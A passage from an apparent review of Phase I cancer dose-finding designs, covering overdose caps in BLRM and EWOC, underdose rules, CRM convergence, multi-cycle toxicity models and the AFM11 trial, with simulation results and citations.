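The overdose probability at 200 mg depends heavily on B. If B is fixed at 1, doubling the dose doubles the odds, and the probability is about 12 percent. If B is fixed at 3, doubling the dose multiplies the odds by eight, and the probability is about 61 percent. The twelve results fit the steeper curve slightly better, because it implies less risk at the lowest doses.

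The veto needn't last long. With the same prior, three more patients at 100 mg without a DLT would reduce the overdose probability at 200 mg to about 22 percent, and the trial could move up to that dose. But those three patients would have taken a dose that is probably too low.

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) penalizes underdosing, but with these probabilities it would also rule out 200 mg unless it rounded up. The BLRM's lack of such a penalty, which Zhang and colleagues mainly blame for its caution, therefore can't be the whole explanation here. Meeting a 25 percent cap on an untried dose requires fairly good evidence about that dose, which patients at much lower doses can't provide.

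### Over-caution in simulations

Zhou and colleagues compared six designs and called EWOC and the BLRM "excessively conservative". Both were safe, but they found the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) less often than the continual reassessment method (CRM) did. The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) was about as accurate as the CRM. Yuan, one of the three statisticians behind the comparison, helped invent BOIN. The FDA pointed out that the conclusions depended on performance measures the three had defined themselves.

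Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of a trial with the seven doses above, a cap of 30 percent and at most 45 patients. In one scenario, the true DLT rate was 5 percent at 100 mg, 23 percent at 200 mg and 58 percent at 400 mg, so 200 mg was the right dose. The BLRM selected it in 56 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. The trials averaged 36 patients, of whom 24 took a dose below 200 mg, including 14 who took 100 mg.

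Most of the failures were trials that ended without an MTD, which happened in 35 percent of all trials. Only 5 percent ended with a recommendation of 100 mg. The cap wasn't the only cause, because the protocol also required that at least six patients had taken a dose, and that its probability of being on target had reached 50 percent, before it could become the MTD. With a narrower target range of 20 to 30 percent and a required probability of 40 percent, 80 percent of trials ended without an MTD.

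An overdose cap can stop a trial soon after it starts, because investigators have no dose left to give if every dose exceeds the cap. Ferreira (2023), in *Model-Based and Model-Assisted Designs for Dose-Escalation*, compared five designs in ten scenarios and found that the BLRM's cap ended a significant number of trials before they reached their planned size.

In the steepest scenario simulated by Zhang and colleagues, about 5 percent of trials ended because every dose broke the cap, although the DLT rate at the lowest dose was only 2.5 percent. At that rate, about 7 percent of trials would have at least one DLT among the first three patients, and almost none would have two. A single DLT was therefore probably enough to end most of the trials that ended this way. Under the 3+3 design, the investigators would have treated three more patients at the same dose before deciding.

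Other comparisons show that a capped design isn't always cautious. Ferreira found that EWOC gave too many patients low doses when the true MTD was high, but escalated too aggressively when it was low. *A Comparison of Model-Free Phase I Dose Escalation Designs*, a 2021 study of designs for two-drug combinations, found that the BLRM treated far more patients at overly toxic combinations than model-free designs did. The statisticians had chosen an informative prior to make the BLRM find the right combination as often as possible. With a more conservative prior, the BLRM protected more patients but found the right combination considerably less often.

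Statisticians also run the BLRM with very different overdose caps. *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2019) allowed it an overdose probability of up to 50 percent, twice the usual limit. Conclusions drawn from simulations of one version of the BLRM may therefore not apply to a version with a different cap.

Whether EWOC seems too cautious also depends on the design it is compared with. It can be slower than the CRM and still do better than accelerated titration designs, which are meant to be fast. These designs treat one patient per dose at first and switch to larger cohorts when side effects appear. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* reports simulations in which EWOC estimated the MTD with less bias than these designs, particularly when the MTD was high, and treated more patients at doses within 15 percent of the MTD.

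### Evidence from real trials

Zhang and colleagues write that the BLRM has been too conservative in real trials as well, but they don't name any of those trials, so this evidence is anecdotal. A stalled trial would be hard to recognise in a published report, because if the investigators stop at 100 mg and call it the MTD, readers can't tell that patients would have tolerated 200 mg. The 53 model-guided trials that Iasonos and O'Quigley reviewed don't settle the question either, because only 12 used EWOC.

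In at least one real trial, dose escalation was not cautious enough. Like the constructed example, the GSK3368715 trial reached the step from 100 to 200 mg without a DLT, but half of the patients at 200 mg then had blood clots. Vetoing that step would probably have seemed frustrating too. The trial can't show that the cap is right in general, but it is a reason not to treat every refusal to double the dose as a fault.

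Clinicians often have a different complaint from statisticians. Many think model-based designs are less conservative than the 3+3 rule and put more patients on toxic doses, according to *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher, 2024). Some also worry that they won't be able to overrule the model.

### What too low a dose costs

An overly cautious cap first harms the patients in the trial, by giving them too low a dose. In the scenario where 200 mg was the right dose, two thirds of patients under the original BLRM took less than that.

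An overly cautious cap may also harm later patients. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* cites evidence that most responses to cancer drugs occur at 80 to 120 percent of the MTD, and warns that a lower dose can lead to a negative phase II or III trial. In Zhang and colleagues' steepest scenario, the BLRM recommended 50 mg in 39 percent of trials and the right dose, 100 mg, in only 32 percent. The DLT rate at 50 mg was 15 percent, just below the target range, even though the dose was half the right one.

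An underdose is also harder to notice than an overdose. Too high a dose causes side effects that investigators can count, and they can reduce the dose in the next trial. When a drug fails because the dose was too low, the result looks the same as if the drug didn't work at any dose, and the company may abandon the drug.

For a drug that reaches its full effect well below the MTD, though, a cautious cap may do no harm and may even lead the trial to a better dose.

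### Raising the cap

The simplest remedy is a higher cap. A 30 percent cap would have allowed 200 mg in the twelve-patient example, where that dose had a 29 percent probability of being an overdose. But Zhang and colleagues used a 30 percent cap in their simulations, and many trials still stalled. A much higher cap gives up most of the protection. With a 50 percent cap, investigators could give any dose with up to an even chance of being an overdose, including 400 mg in the example.

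Another option is to start with a low cap and raise it during the trial. Investigators know little at first and could make a large mistake, but once they have more data they can treat overdosing and underdosing alike. Wheeler and colleagues describe several such schedules for EWOC, including some that investigators have used in real trials. One keeps the cap at 25 percent for the second through ninth patients, then adds 5 percentage points per patient until it reaches 50 percent. Another raises the cap in small equal steps, reaching 50 percent halfway through the trial.

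A rising cap also helps with the final recommendation. When an EWOC trial with a 25 percent cap ends, the investigators can recommend either the dose that the next patient would have received or the median of the posterior distribution of the MTD. The next patient's dose tends to be too low, and *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* makes the same criticism of EWOC. The median may be much higher than any dose patients have taken, and it tended to be too high in simulations by Wheeler and colleagues. Once the cap reaches 50 percent, the two doses are the same.

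A cap that rises on a fixed schedule risks raising the dose immediately after a DLT. Wheeler found that in the simulated 5-fluorouracil trial, the cap would have had to rise from 25 to 34 percent after the first DLT for the next patient to receive a higher dose. Later in the trial, a cap of about 30 percent was sometimes enough, because each new result moved the posterior distribution less. Real trials have used increases of 4 or 5 percentage points.

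Such moves were rare in the larger simulations by Wheeler and colleagues, following fewer than one in 200 increases in the cap. When investigators could choose any dose, these moves raised it by at most 11 mg/m². With six fixed dose levels, the moves were even rarer, but each raised the dose by 50 mg/m².

### A cap that depends on the results

Wheeler and colleagues proposed raising the cap only after a patient without a DLT. The cap for the next patient is

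starting cap + (50% − starting cap) × (patients without a DLT, not counting the first) / S,

up to a maximum of 50 percent. The constant S sets how quickly the cap rises. For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one in three, Wheeler and colleagues set S to about 12.7, so that the cap would reach 50 percent around the middle of the trial if patients had DLTs at the target rate. With a starting cap of 25 percent, each patient without a DLT adds about 2 percentage points, and a patient with a DLT adds nothing. The cap therefore rises faster when the drug looks safe, and the dose can't rise straight after a DLT.

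In the simulations, this rule found the MTD about as well as the fixed schedules did, and better than a constant 25 percent cap in most scenarios, but it led to somewhat more DLTs on average. Loosening the cap improves accuracy with most drugs but reduces protection against a drug that is toxic from the start.

Another weakness of the rule is that it counts a patient without a DLT at 10 mg as much as one at 100 mg, although the patient at 10 mg provides far less evidence about the next dose. With the settings above, twelve patients without a DLT would raise the cap to about 47 percent. That would allow 200 mg and put 400 mg, with an overdose probability of 46.7 percent, right at the limit. A rule against skipping levels would still keep the next cohort at 200 mg.

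### Smaller steps and more information

Changing the dose levels may work better than changing the cap. Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, point out that the constructed example doubles the dose between the fourth and fifth levels, which traditional trials very rarely do. They suggest the model may have been right to reject that step, and ask whether it would have allowed a 40 percent increase.

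With the broad prior from Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the overdose probability at 140 mg is about 17 percent, well below the cap, so the cap would allow that dose. A second increase of 40 percent would bring the trial to 196 mg, so the smaller steps would require one extra cohort. Treating three more patients at 100 mg would also have added one cohort, but patients at 140 mg would get a dose more likely to help them, and their results would provide more evidence about 200 mg.

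Small steps require more patients when a trial starts far below the MTD. Going from 10 to 200 mg takes four steps on the original ladder, but about nine if each step raises the dose by 40 percent. At three patients per level, the extra steps would add about 15 patients, most of them at very low doses. Investigators therefore usually make large increases first and smaller ones later.

They can also give the model more data. *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) extends the BLRM with measurements of how patients' bodies absorb and clear the drug. In the first of its four simulated examples, the share of trials that recommended a dose within the target range rose from 69 to 90 percent. The gain presumably depends on how well those measurements predict side effects, which may be unknown when a drug is first given to patients.

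### A penalty for underdosing

Zhang and colleagues preferred to change the decision rule. In their simplest version, the trial moves up one level whenever the current dose's underdose probability is more than three times its overdose probability, even if the next dose exceeds the overdose cap. At 100 mg in the example, the underdose probability is 77.7 percent and the overdose probability is 3.7 percent, so the next cohort would get 200 mg.

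This rule doesn't depend on the next dose. If the level above 100 mg were 800 mg, with an overdose probability of almost 60 percent, the rule would still allow it. A second version compares the underdose probability at the current dose with the overdose probability at the next dose, multiplied by the ratio of the next dose to the current one. For 200 mg, 77.7 is greater than 2 × 29.0, or 58, so the trial moves up. If the next level were 400 mg, 77.7 would be less than 4 × 46.7, or 187, and the ordinary cap would apply.

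The table gives the results for the scenario where 200 mg was the right dose and the target range was 16 to 33 percent.

| Average result | Original BLRM | Rule based on the current dose | Rule based on the next dose as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that found the right dose | 56% | 75% | 62% |
| Trials that ended without an MTD | 35% | 14% | 29% |
| Patients below the right dose | 24.1 | 17.1 | 21.9 |
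| Patients at the right dose | 9.0 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Patients above the right dose | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| DLTs per trial | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The first rule seems like a good trade-off here, because seven fewer patients per trial receive an underdose and between one and two more receive an overdose. The second rule achieves less, but with almost no loss of safety.

With the narrower target range, the first rule's greater accuracy comes with a much larger increase in overdoses and DLTs. It found the right dose in 44 percent of trials instead of 18 percent, but patients treated above the right dose rose from 2.2 to 6.1 per trial, and DLTs rose from 5.2 to 7.8. Most of the extra overdoses were at 400 mg, where more than half of patients would have a DLT.

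The gains also shrank when Zhang and colleagues generated the true DLT rates at random instead of using a smooth curve. The first rule then found the right dose 2 to 8 percentage points more often, depending on the target range and how they generated the rates, compared with 19 points in the scenario above.

*On the Relative Conservativeness of Bayesian Logistic Regression Method* (Yang, Cheng and Lin, 2024) builds on this work by suggesting a dose-switching rule for the standard BLRM. Zhang and colleagues describe such a rule in an earlier design without a dose-toxicity curve. If the evidence that a dose is the MTD is overwhelming, the next patient gets that dose regardless of the cap. Such a rule can't help in the twelve-patient example, because nobody has taken 200 mg and there is no overwhelming evidence about it.

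Nizzardo and colleagues combined an underdose rule with an additional safeguard. When clinicians report side effects that are too mild to count as DLTs but suggest that higher doses would cause DLTs, the model raises its risk estimates. In simulations, this version recommended toxic doses significantly less often without becoming worse at finding the MTD. It also gives doctors some influence over the model's recommendations.

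### The case against a formal rule

Frankel and colleagues doubt that most trials need an underdose rule. The BLRM sets limits on the dose, and doctors decide within those limits. They can consider side effects that almost counted as DLTs, problems in later treatment cycles and levels of the drug in the blood. If every patient at a dose has moderate side effects but none has a DLT, the dose may already be too high, though a rule based only on DLTs would call for a higher one. Frankel and colleagues ask what an underdose rule would add if the lead investigator has seen all of this and prefers not to escalate.

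Trials still work this way. In *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, an antibody that directs immune cells at tumours, new patients could receive a dose only if its overdose probability was below 25 percent. The investigators then considered the model's recommendation along with laboratory results, drug levels and other safety data.

This is a good argument against forcing doctors to escalate, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the cap. Doctors can use their judgment to choose a lower dose than the cap allows, but not a higher one. In the twelve-patient example, doctors who were convinced that 200 mg was safe still couldn't give it. They could only ask for an intermediate dose, if the protocol allowed one, or treat another cohort at 100 mg.

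Frankel and colleagues also question the idea of an underdose. They know of no clinical data that support any particular target toxicity rate, and ask whether a range of 0 to 33 percent would be as reasonable as 16 to 33 percent. With the wider range, 100 mg in the example has a 96 percent probability of being acceptable, so the trial has found a tolerable dose instead of getting stuck. Neuenschwander, who helped introduce the BLRM, told them that he now prefers a range of acceptable toxicity, such as 0 to 15 percent in some settings.

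A range that starts at zero makes even 10 mg acceptable, so a trial could settle on a dose that is safe only because it has no effect. To avoid this, investigators need other evidence that a dose is high enough, such as signs that the drug is acting on its target in the body or the number of cycles patients can tolerate. When available, this evidence is a better guide than the number of DLTs.

Frankel and colleagues do consider underdose rules appropriate for short treatments meant to cure, where there may be no second chance to give enough of the drug. They also suggest them for drugs that prevent graft rejection. Underdosing these drugs causes an injury that doctors can observe, so investigators can weigh the rejection rate at low doses directly against the DLT rate at high ones.

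## Can a design that avoids risk still learn the right dose?

A trial that stalls under an overdose cap yields little information about the higher doses, because nobody takes them. A trial without a cap can get stuck similarly. The continual reassessment method (CRM) and escalation with overdose control (EWOC) both give each patient the dose that looks best at that moment, without accounting for how much the result would help later patients. Cheung calls this approach myopic and notes that most model-based designs use it.

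A more informative dose may be worse for the patient who takes it but lead to better doses for later patients. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) treats this trade-off as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more.

### How a trial gets stuck

Cheung gives an example in which the target rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is 20 percent and patients are treated in groups of two. The design uses the observed DLT rates without fitting a curve, and assumes only that the risk doesn't fall as the dose rises. Two patients take dose 1 without a DLT, and then one of two patients at dose 2 has one. The estimates are 0 percent for dose 1 and 50 percent for dose 2, so the trial returns to dose 1. However many patients then take dose 1 without a DLT, the estimate for dose 2 stays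 at 50 percent, and nobody takes dose 2 again. If the true rate at dose 2 is exactly 20 percent, the chance of getting stuck like this is at least 36 percent, the probability of one or more DLTs in two patients.

A dose-toxicity curve can help, because good results at dose 1 also lower the estimated toxicity of dose 2. But the curve can also keep a trial at the wrong dose. Take the sarcoma trial's skeleton, with guesses of 5, 20, 40 and 80 percent and a target of 30 percent. Suppose the true rates are 10 percent at dose 3 and 30 percent at dose 4, so dose 4 is the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). After many patients at dose 3, the model's estimate for that dose will be close to the correct 10 percent. The value of a that gives 10 percent at dose 3 gives 57 percent at dose 4, so dose 3 still looks closer to the target. The CRM then keeps giving dose 3 indefinitely, because more patients only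 make the estimate at that dose more precise.

If early results had instead taken the same trial to dose 4 and kept it there for a while, the model would have estimated the 30 percent rate correctly and the trial would have stayed at that dose. Chance results in the first few patients can therefore determine which dose the trial settles on.

### When the CRM converges

A design converges to the MTD if, with enough patients, it eventually gives the MTD and never leaves it. The CRM converges when its curve is correct, and Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that it also converges with some incorrect curves. Roughly, their condition is that the curve must pick out the true MTD whichever dose's true rate it is fitted to. The sarcoma example fails this condition because fitting the curve to the true rate at dose 3 picks out dose 3 instead of the true MTD.

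The dose-toxicity curves of real drugs may often fail to meet the conditions for convergence to the MTD too. Oron and Hoff describe an earlier study in which most randomly generated curves didn't meet them, either for a one-parameter CRM or for an interval design.

A weaker guarantee is easier to obtain. Investigators can choose an interval around the target, such as 14 to 26 percent for a target of 20, and require that every patient after some point receive a dose whose true DLT rate lies inside it. Lee and Cheung showed in 2009 how to build a CRM skeleton for an interval of any chosen width, and Azriel later proved that their conditions guarantee convergence to the interval. If the true dose-toxicity curve is steep, the MTD may be the only dose inside the interval, and the trial will then find it. If the curve is shallow, the trial may settle on a neighbouring dose that is nearly as good.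 Cheung warns that a narrow interval doesn't ensure good results in a small trial.

### Why no design can always settle on the right dose

*The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* (Azriel, Mandel and Rinott, 2010) proves more generally that if investigators assume only that the DLT rate rises with dose, no design is certain to settle on the MTD for every possible dose-toxicity curve.

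Two imaginary drugs show why. Both have DLT rates of 5 percent at dose 1 and 15 percent at dose 2, and the target rate is 25 percent. At dose 3, drug A has a rate of 50 percent and drug B has a rate of 25 percent. The MTD is therefore dose 2 for drug A and dose 3 for drug B.

A design that works for drug A must stop giving dose 3 after a finite number of results. Say it stops after two DLTs in four patients at that dose. That result has a probability of 38 percent with drug A, but also 21 percent with drug B. From then on everyone takes dose 2, where the drugs are identical, so no later result can reveal that stopping was a mistake with drug B. Waiting for more evidence before giving up on dose 3 makes this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

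So if each patient gets the dose currently estimated to be the MTD, that estimate can't converge to the true MTD for every dose-toxicity curve. Azriel and colleagues add that the same argument applies to models with two or more unknown parameters, which results at a single dose can't determine. A one-parameter model avoids this problem only if its curve is right, or wrong in a way that doesn't prevent convergence.

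The theorem applies to trials that could go on forever. In a trial of 30 patients, imprecise estimates are a more immediate problem. Even when a design converges, halving the error in an estimated DLT rate takes about four times as many patients. Still, the theorem shows that enrolling more patients wouldn't necessarily correct an early mistake.

### EWOC's guarantee

Tighiouart and Rogatko present a theorem by Zacks, Rogatko and Babb that, under EWOC, the probability of a dose far from the true MTD shrinks to zero as the number of patients grows. EWOC's cap doesn't prevent this because, as the posterior distribution narrows, its 25th percentile and median both approach the true MTD.

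The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The investigators must know one dose that carries no risk, another that carries a known, high risk, and the correct form of the curve between them, so that only its steepness is unknown. The prior must treat every steepness in a bounded range as equally likely, and the true value must lie in that range. The theorem also assumes that the design can choose any dose on a continuous scale. It doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because that result assumes far less about the curve.

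A fixed cap also slows learning. In simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih, which Tighiouart and Rogatko summarise, EWOC with a fixed cap generally converged more slowly than either the CRM or EWOC with a rising cap. Both versions of EWOC overdosed fewer patients than the CRM.

### Testing two doses instead of one

A design can find the MTD for every increasing curve if it keeps testing a neighbouring dose. Azriel and colleagues adapted a 1981 method by Mukerjee that treats patients in pairs. One patient gets a dose with an estimated DLT rate just below the target, and the other gets the next dose up. The trial eventually settles on the two doses on either side of the target, and because it keeps collecting data at both, the data show which is closer. However, about half the patients get the wrong one of the two.

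The randomised version by Azriel and colleagues reduces the number of patients who get the less promising dose. The kth time the design chooses between the same two doses, it gives the less promising one with probability 1/k. Over 100 such choices, only about five patients would get that dose, yet the design never stops testing it entirely. In small trials, though, they found that splitting patients more evenly at first worked better.

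The guarantee brings little benefit at realistic trial sizes. In one of their simulations, with six doses, 30 patients and a target of 30 percent, the CRM found the MTD in 58 percent of trials and Mukerjee's method found it in 55 percent. The CRM also gave the MTD to 43 percent of patients, compared with 34 percent for Mukerjee's method. On a much flatter curve, the CRM found the MTD slightly less often than the other designs, but no design found it in much more than 30 percent of trials with 30 patients.

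### The same patients in a different order

Oron and Hoff studied how much luck matters in trials of ordinary size. They compared the CRM and an interval design with an up-and-down rule, which lowers the dose after every DLT and raises it after two patients in a row without one. The table gives results from 2,000 simulated trials, each with seven doses, 25 patients and a different random curve.

| Share of simulated trials | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down rule |
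|---|---|---|---|
| Found the MTD | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Gave the MTD to at least half the patients | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| Gave the MTD to fewer patients than an equal split between doses would | 29% | 29% | 14% |

The three designs found the MTD about equally often, but patients' treatment depended much more on chance under the CRM and the interval design. In another simulation, with 16 cohorts of two, the CRM's most common result was that 11 of the 15 cohorts after the first received the MTD, but in 14 percent of trials no more than two did. In a scenario where the starting dose was the MTD, about a fifth of CRM trials left it immediately and never returned.

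To find out why the number of cohorts given the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) varied, Oron and Hoff fixed the tolerances of 32 imaginary patients and changed only the order in which they joined the trial. The number varied almost as much as before, so most of the variation came from the order of the patients rather than from which patients the trial recruited.

Early results matter so much because the CRM gives each cohort only the dose that currently looks best. After a few cohorts, one more result rarely changes which dose that is, even though the estimates are still very imprecise. About half of the CRM trials had given the same dose to five cohorts in a row by the eighth cohort, and 80 to 90 percent had done so by the twelfth. The trials that settled early were no more likely to have settled on the right dose. Repeated recommendations of the same dose are therefore a poor reason to end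 a trial.

The CRM's success also depended on the prior. When the highest dose was the MTD, the CRM found it in 7 to 41 percent of trials, depending on which of three priors Oron and Hoff used.

### The case for the CRM

Other statisticians published commentaries on these simulations, and Oron and Hoff replied in *Small-sample behavior of novel phase i designs* (2013). Supporters of the CRM, including O'Quigley, had long seen settling as a strength, since a trial that has found a good dose should keep giving it. They also had evidence that the CRM uses its data well. In earlier simulations that Oron and Hoff cite, a one-parameter CRM chose an acceptable dose almost as often as a hypothetical trial in which the doses each patient could tolerate were known exactly.

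The CRM also gives the MTD to more patients on average, as Oron and Hoff acknowledge. Someone deciding whether to join a trial can't know how well it will go, so the average matters more to that person than the variation between trials. The up-and-down rule is more consistent partly because it keeps moving between doses, which prevents the best results as well as many of the worst. But for a company testing a single drug, a 29 percent chance of giving hardly anyone the right dose is a serious risk, even if the average over many drugs is high.

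### Designs that plan ahead

A design could also choose doses partly for the information they would provide. In *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) simulated trials that always gave the dose that looked best. In their simplest model, a straight line with a continuous outcome, 1.9 percent of trials were stuck at the lowest or highest dose after 100 patients, and the figure was still 1.8 percent after 400. When the aim was to find the peak of a curve, as in a search for the dose with the most benefit and least harm, about 11 percent got stuck.

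Starting with eight patients instead of two eliminated the problem in the straight-line model. But half of those patients took the highest dose, which no first trial of a cancer drug could allow. A design that aimed only to learn the line would keep alternating between the lowest and highest doses. Fedorov and colleagues therefore add a penalty for doses far from the estimated best one, and with it no straight-line trial got stuck.

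Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I*, apply the idea to cancer trials. They minimise the expected value of

loss to patient 1 + loss to patient 2 + … + loss to the last patient + loss from error in the final MTD estimate.

Each patient's loss is the three-to-one loss from EWOC. EWOC minimises that loss for each patient separately, but minimising the sum over all patients may mean giving an early patient a slightly worse dose if the result would help enough later patients.

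Solving the problem exactly would mean considering every possible future result and every dose that might follow it, which is far too much to compute. Bartroff and Lai instead use a method called rollout. For each dose the next patient might get, a computer simulates the rest of the trial many times, using EWOC to choose all later doses. The patient then gets the dose with the lowest average total loss. Simulating one trial of 24 patients took 49 minutes on a desktop computer.

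The faster hybrid design gives a weighted average of two doses, the one EWOC would give and one chosen to reveal how steep the curve is. At the start of a trial, the second dose gets a weight of about 12 percent. If EWOC would give 200 mg and the more informative dose is 300 mg, the patient gets about 212 mg.

The table gives their results for 24-patient trials of 5-fluorouracil, with the true MTD drawn at random from the prior.

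| Design | Total loss | Patients above the MTD | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.81 | 29% | 28% |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 23% | 25% |
| EWOC | 1.13 | 20% | 26% |
| CRM | 1.65 | 63% | 36% |
| Learning only | 1.71 | 12% | 23% |
| 3+3 with ten dose levels | 1.87 | 1% | 17% |

Rollout's total loss was 28 percent lower than EWOC's, but it overdosed 29 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent under EWOC. That is more than EWOC's 25 percent cap would allow on average. The CRM looks bad here partly because the score uses EWOC's loss, but its final estimate of the MTD was the most accurate in the table by a small margin.

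Error in the final estimate makes up only about 2 percent of rollout's total loss. Nearly all of rollout's gain therefore went to patients in the trial, mostly through better doses later on, rather than to future patients.

Bartroff and Lai also tested a drug that was more toxic than expected, with an MTD near the bottom of the range. Rollout gave 39 percent of patients an overdose, compared with 46 percent for EWOC and 65 percent for the CRM. When the first six patients went through a cautious stage similar to the 3+3 design, rollout's overdose rate fell to 33 percent.

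Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, offer a simpler design that looks only one patient ahead. It minimises the current patient's expected loss plus a weight times the next patient's. With drugs drawn from the prior, it overdosed 27 to 30 percent of patients, compared with 37 percent under EWOC with a rising cap. For one drug with a low MTD, however, it overdosed 89 percent and EWOC 73 percent, though most of the overdoses were slight.

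The new design was also often incoherent, with about one dose change in seven going the wrong way. EWOC made no such changes in the same comparison. Bartroff and Lai give a rule that would block incoherent changes, but blocking them might lose some of the information the design was meant to collect.

### May a trial use a patient to learn?

O'Quigley and others object to such designs on principle. O'Quigley and Conaway hold that patients in a phase I trial must get the best available dose themselves. Shu and O'Quigley wrote in 2008 that optimising a design for anything else is "not acceptable". A dose chosen to benefit someone else could waste a patient's last chance of treatment or injure them.

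Azriel and colleagues reply that it isn't obvious investigators should accept this requirement, since a design that follows it can't be relied on to find the MTD. Later patients, some of them in the same trial, also have a claim to good treatment.

Ordinary practice doesn't follow the requirement strictly either. Nearly every trial starts at a dose the investigators expect to be too low, and most forbid skipping levels even when a much higher dose looks best under the model. The first patients therefore give up some chance of benefit so that the investigators can learn safely. Most people accept this because the low dose also protects those patients from the possible harms of a drug nobody has taken before.

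Giving a patient more than the best-looking dose to learn from the result is harder to defend, because that patient takes on extra risk mainly for the sake of others. Investigators could agree on a cap for each patient's probability of overdose and let the design depart from the best-looking dose only within that cap. Bartroff and Lai describe an earlier design by Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger that chooses the most informative dose such a cap allows. In the 2010 simulations, a version with a 5 percent cap overdosed only 4 percent of patients. But its total loss was 1.96, higher than the ten-level 3+3 design's, because it kept so many patients at doses far too low to help them.

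## Which harms does the toxicity bound miss?

An overdose cap limits the probability of one event, usually a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) in the first treatment cycle. If a harm comes later, or doesn't meet the protocol's definition, the patient counts in the model as having had no DLT. This happened with some of the patients who had blood clots in the GSK3368715 trial.

### Harm after the first cycle

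Suppose a drug has a 20 percent risk of a DLT in every cycle. A trial that follows patients for one cycle will measure a rate within the usual target range. But if patients keep taking the drug, 49 percent of them (1 − 0.8³) will have a DLT within three cycles.

Watching each cohort for three cycles before choosing the next dose would catch later DLTs, but the trial would take far longer and more patients would drop out before the end. The time-to-event CRM (TITE-CRM) avoids the wait by using patients' results before their follow-up is complete. In the ordinary CRM, a patient without a DLT contributes a factor of 1 − p to the likelihood, where p is the DLT risk at that dose. In the TITE-CRM, a patient who is halfway through the observation period without a DLT contributes 1 − 0.5p. If p is 40 percent, the factor is 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the unfinished result is weaker evidence that the dose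 is safe. This simple weighting assumes that DLTs are spread evenly over the period. If most of them come near the end, half the follow-up should get much less than half the weight.

Widmer, Weber and colleagues (2024) went further in *TITE-CLRM* and modelled the risk in each cycle separately. They apply the overdose cap to the cumulative risk over the whole treatment. Investigators may give a dose only if the posterior probability that its three-cycle DLT risk exceeds 33 percent is below 25 percent. This is much stricter than applying the same numbers to one cycle, because a constant risk of about 12.5 percent per cycle adds up to 33 percent over three cycles.

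They compared this model with two versions of the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), one using DLTs from the first cycle and one using DLTs from all three. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated trials, without dropouts, that chose a dose with a three-cycle DLT risk between 16 and 33 percent.

| How the DLT risk changes from cycle to cycle | BLRM, one cycle | BLRM, three cycles | Multi-cycle model |
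|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Stays the same | 20% | 87% | 89% |
| Rises | 1% | 87% | 84% |

Nearly all the failures of the one-cycle BLRM were doses that were too high. This is partly true by definition, because the simulations judged a one-cycle method by the risk over three cycles. But patients who take a drug for months face that three-cycle risk even if the protocol measures only the first cycle.

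The three-cycle BLRM was almost as accurate as the multi-cycle model but much slower, and some of its simulated trials lasted more than eight years when many patients dropped out. The multi-cycle model was the fastest method tested, but it ended 7 to 15 percent of trials without recommending a dose because every dose looked too toxic. The one-cycle BLRM almost never did this.

A toxicity bound can miss harms that appear after the observation period ends. In *Current issues in dose-finding designs*, Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) describe a trial of a drug that prepares patients for a stem cell transplant. The investigators chose a dose with the TITE-CRM and treated more patients at it. Longer follow-up then linked that dose with the shortest survival. Thall and colleagues add that few trials use designs for late side effects, although the software is free.

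### When a death counts as one DLT

In most designs, a patient who dies and a patient whose liver tests return to normal within a week each count as one DLT.

Some designs replace the yes-or-no result with a score. *Dose-finding designs using a novel quasi-continuous endpoint for multiple toxicities* combines a patient's side effects into a single number, and one of its rules raises or lowers the dose according to how far the average score is from a target. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* describes a generalised version of the Bayesian optimal interval design that similarly compares the average score at the current dose with two fixed boundaries.

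Somebody has to choose the scores, and averaging them can still hide the differences in severity they were meant to capture. Suppose a death scores 1 and a reversible DLT scores 0.25. Among six patients, one death and four reversible DLTs both give an average of 0.17, but many doctors would stop the trial after the death and only lower the dose after the four DLTs. A separate limit on the probability of death would avoid this problem, but trials of a few dozen patients provide almost no direct evidence about a risk of 1 or 2 percent.

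Norris (2020) observes in *What Were They Thinking?* that papers on graded side effects typically leave fatal ones out of the possible outcomes.

### The AFM11 trial

AFM11 was an antibody-like drug that brought a patient's T cells into contact with cancerous B cells so that the T cells would kill them. *Safety of AFM11 in the treatment of patients with B-cell malignancies* (Topp, Dlugosz-Danecka and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials, one in lymphoma and one in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The leukaemia trial began in October 2016 and treated 17 adults who had relapsed, most of them after at least four earlier treatments. It used a variant of the 3+3 design that allows fewer than three patients at the lowest doses.

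Each patient received a continuous infusion for two weeks, with a higher dose in the second week. Doctors had used the same approach with blinatumomab, an approved drug of the same kind, to reduce the risk of neurological side effects and a dangerous immune reaction.

| Cohort | Dose in week 1 (μg/kg) | Dose in week 2 (μg/kg) | Patients | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 2 | 0 |
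| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |

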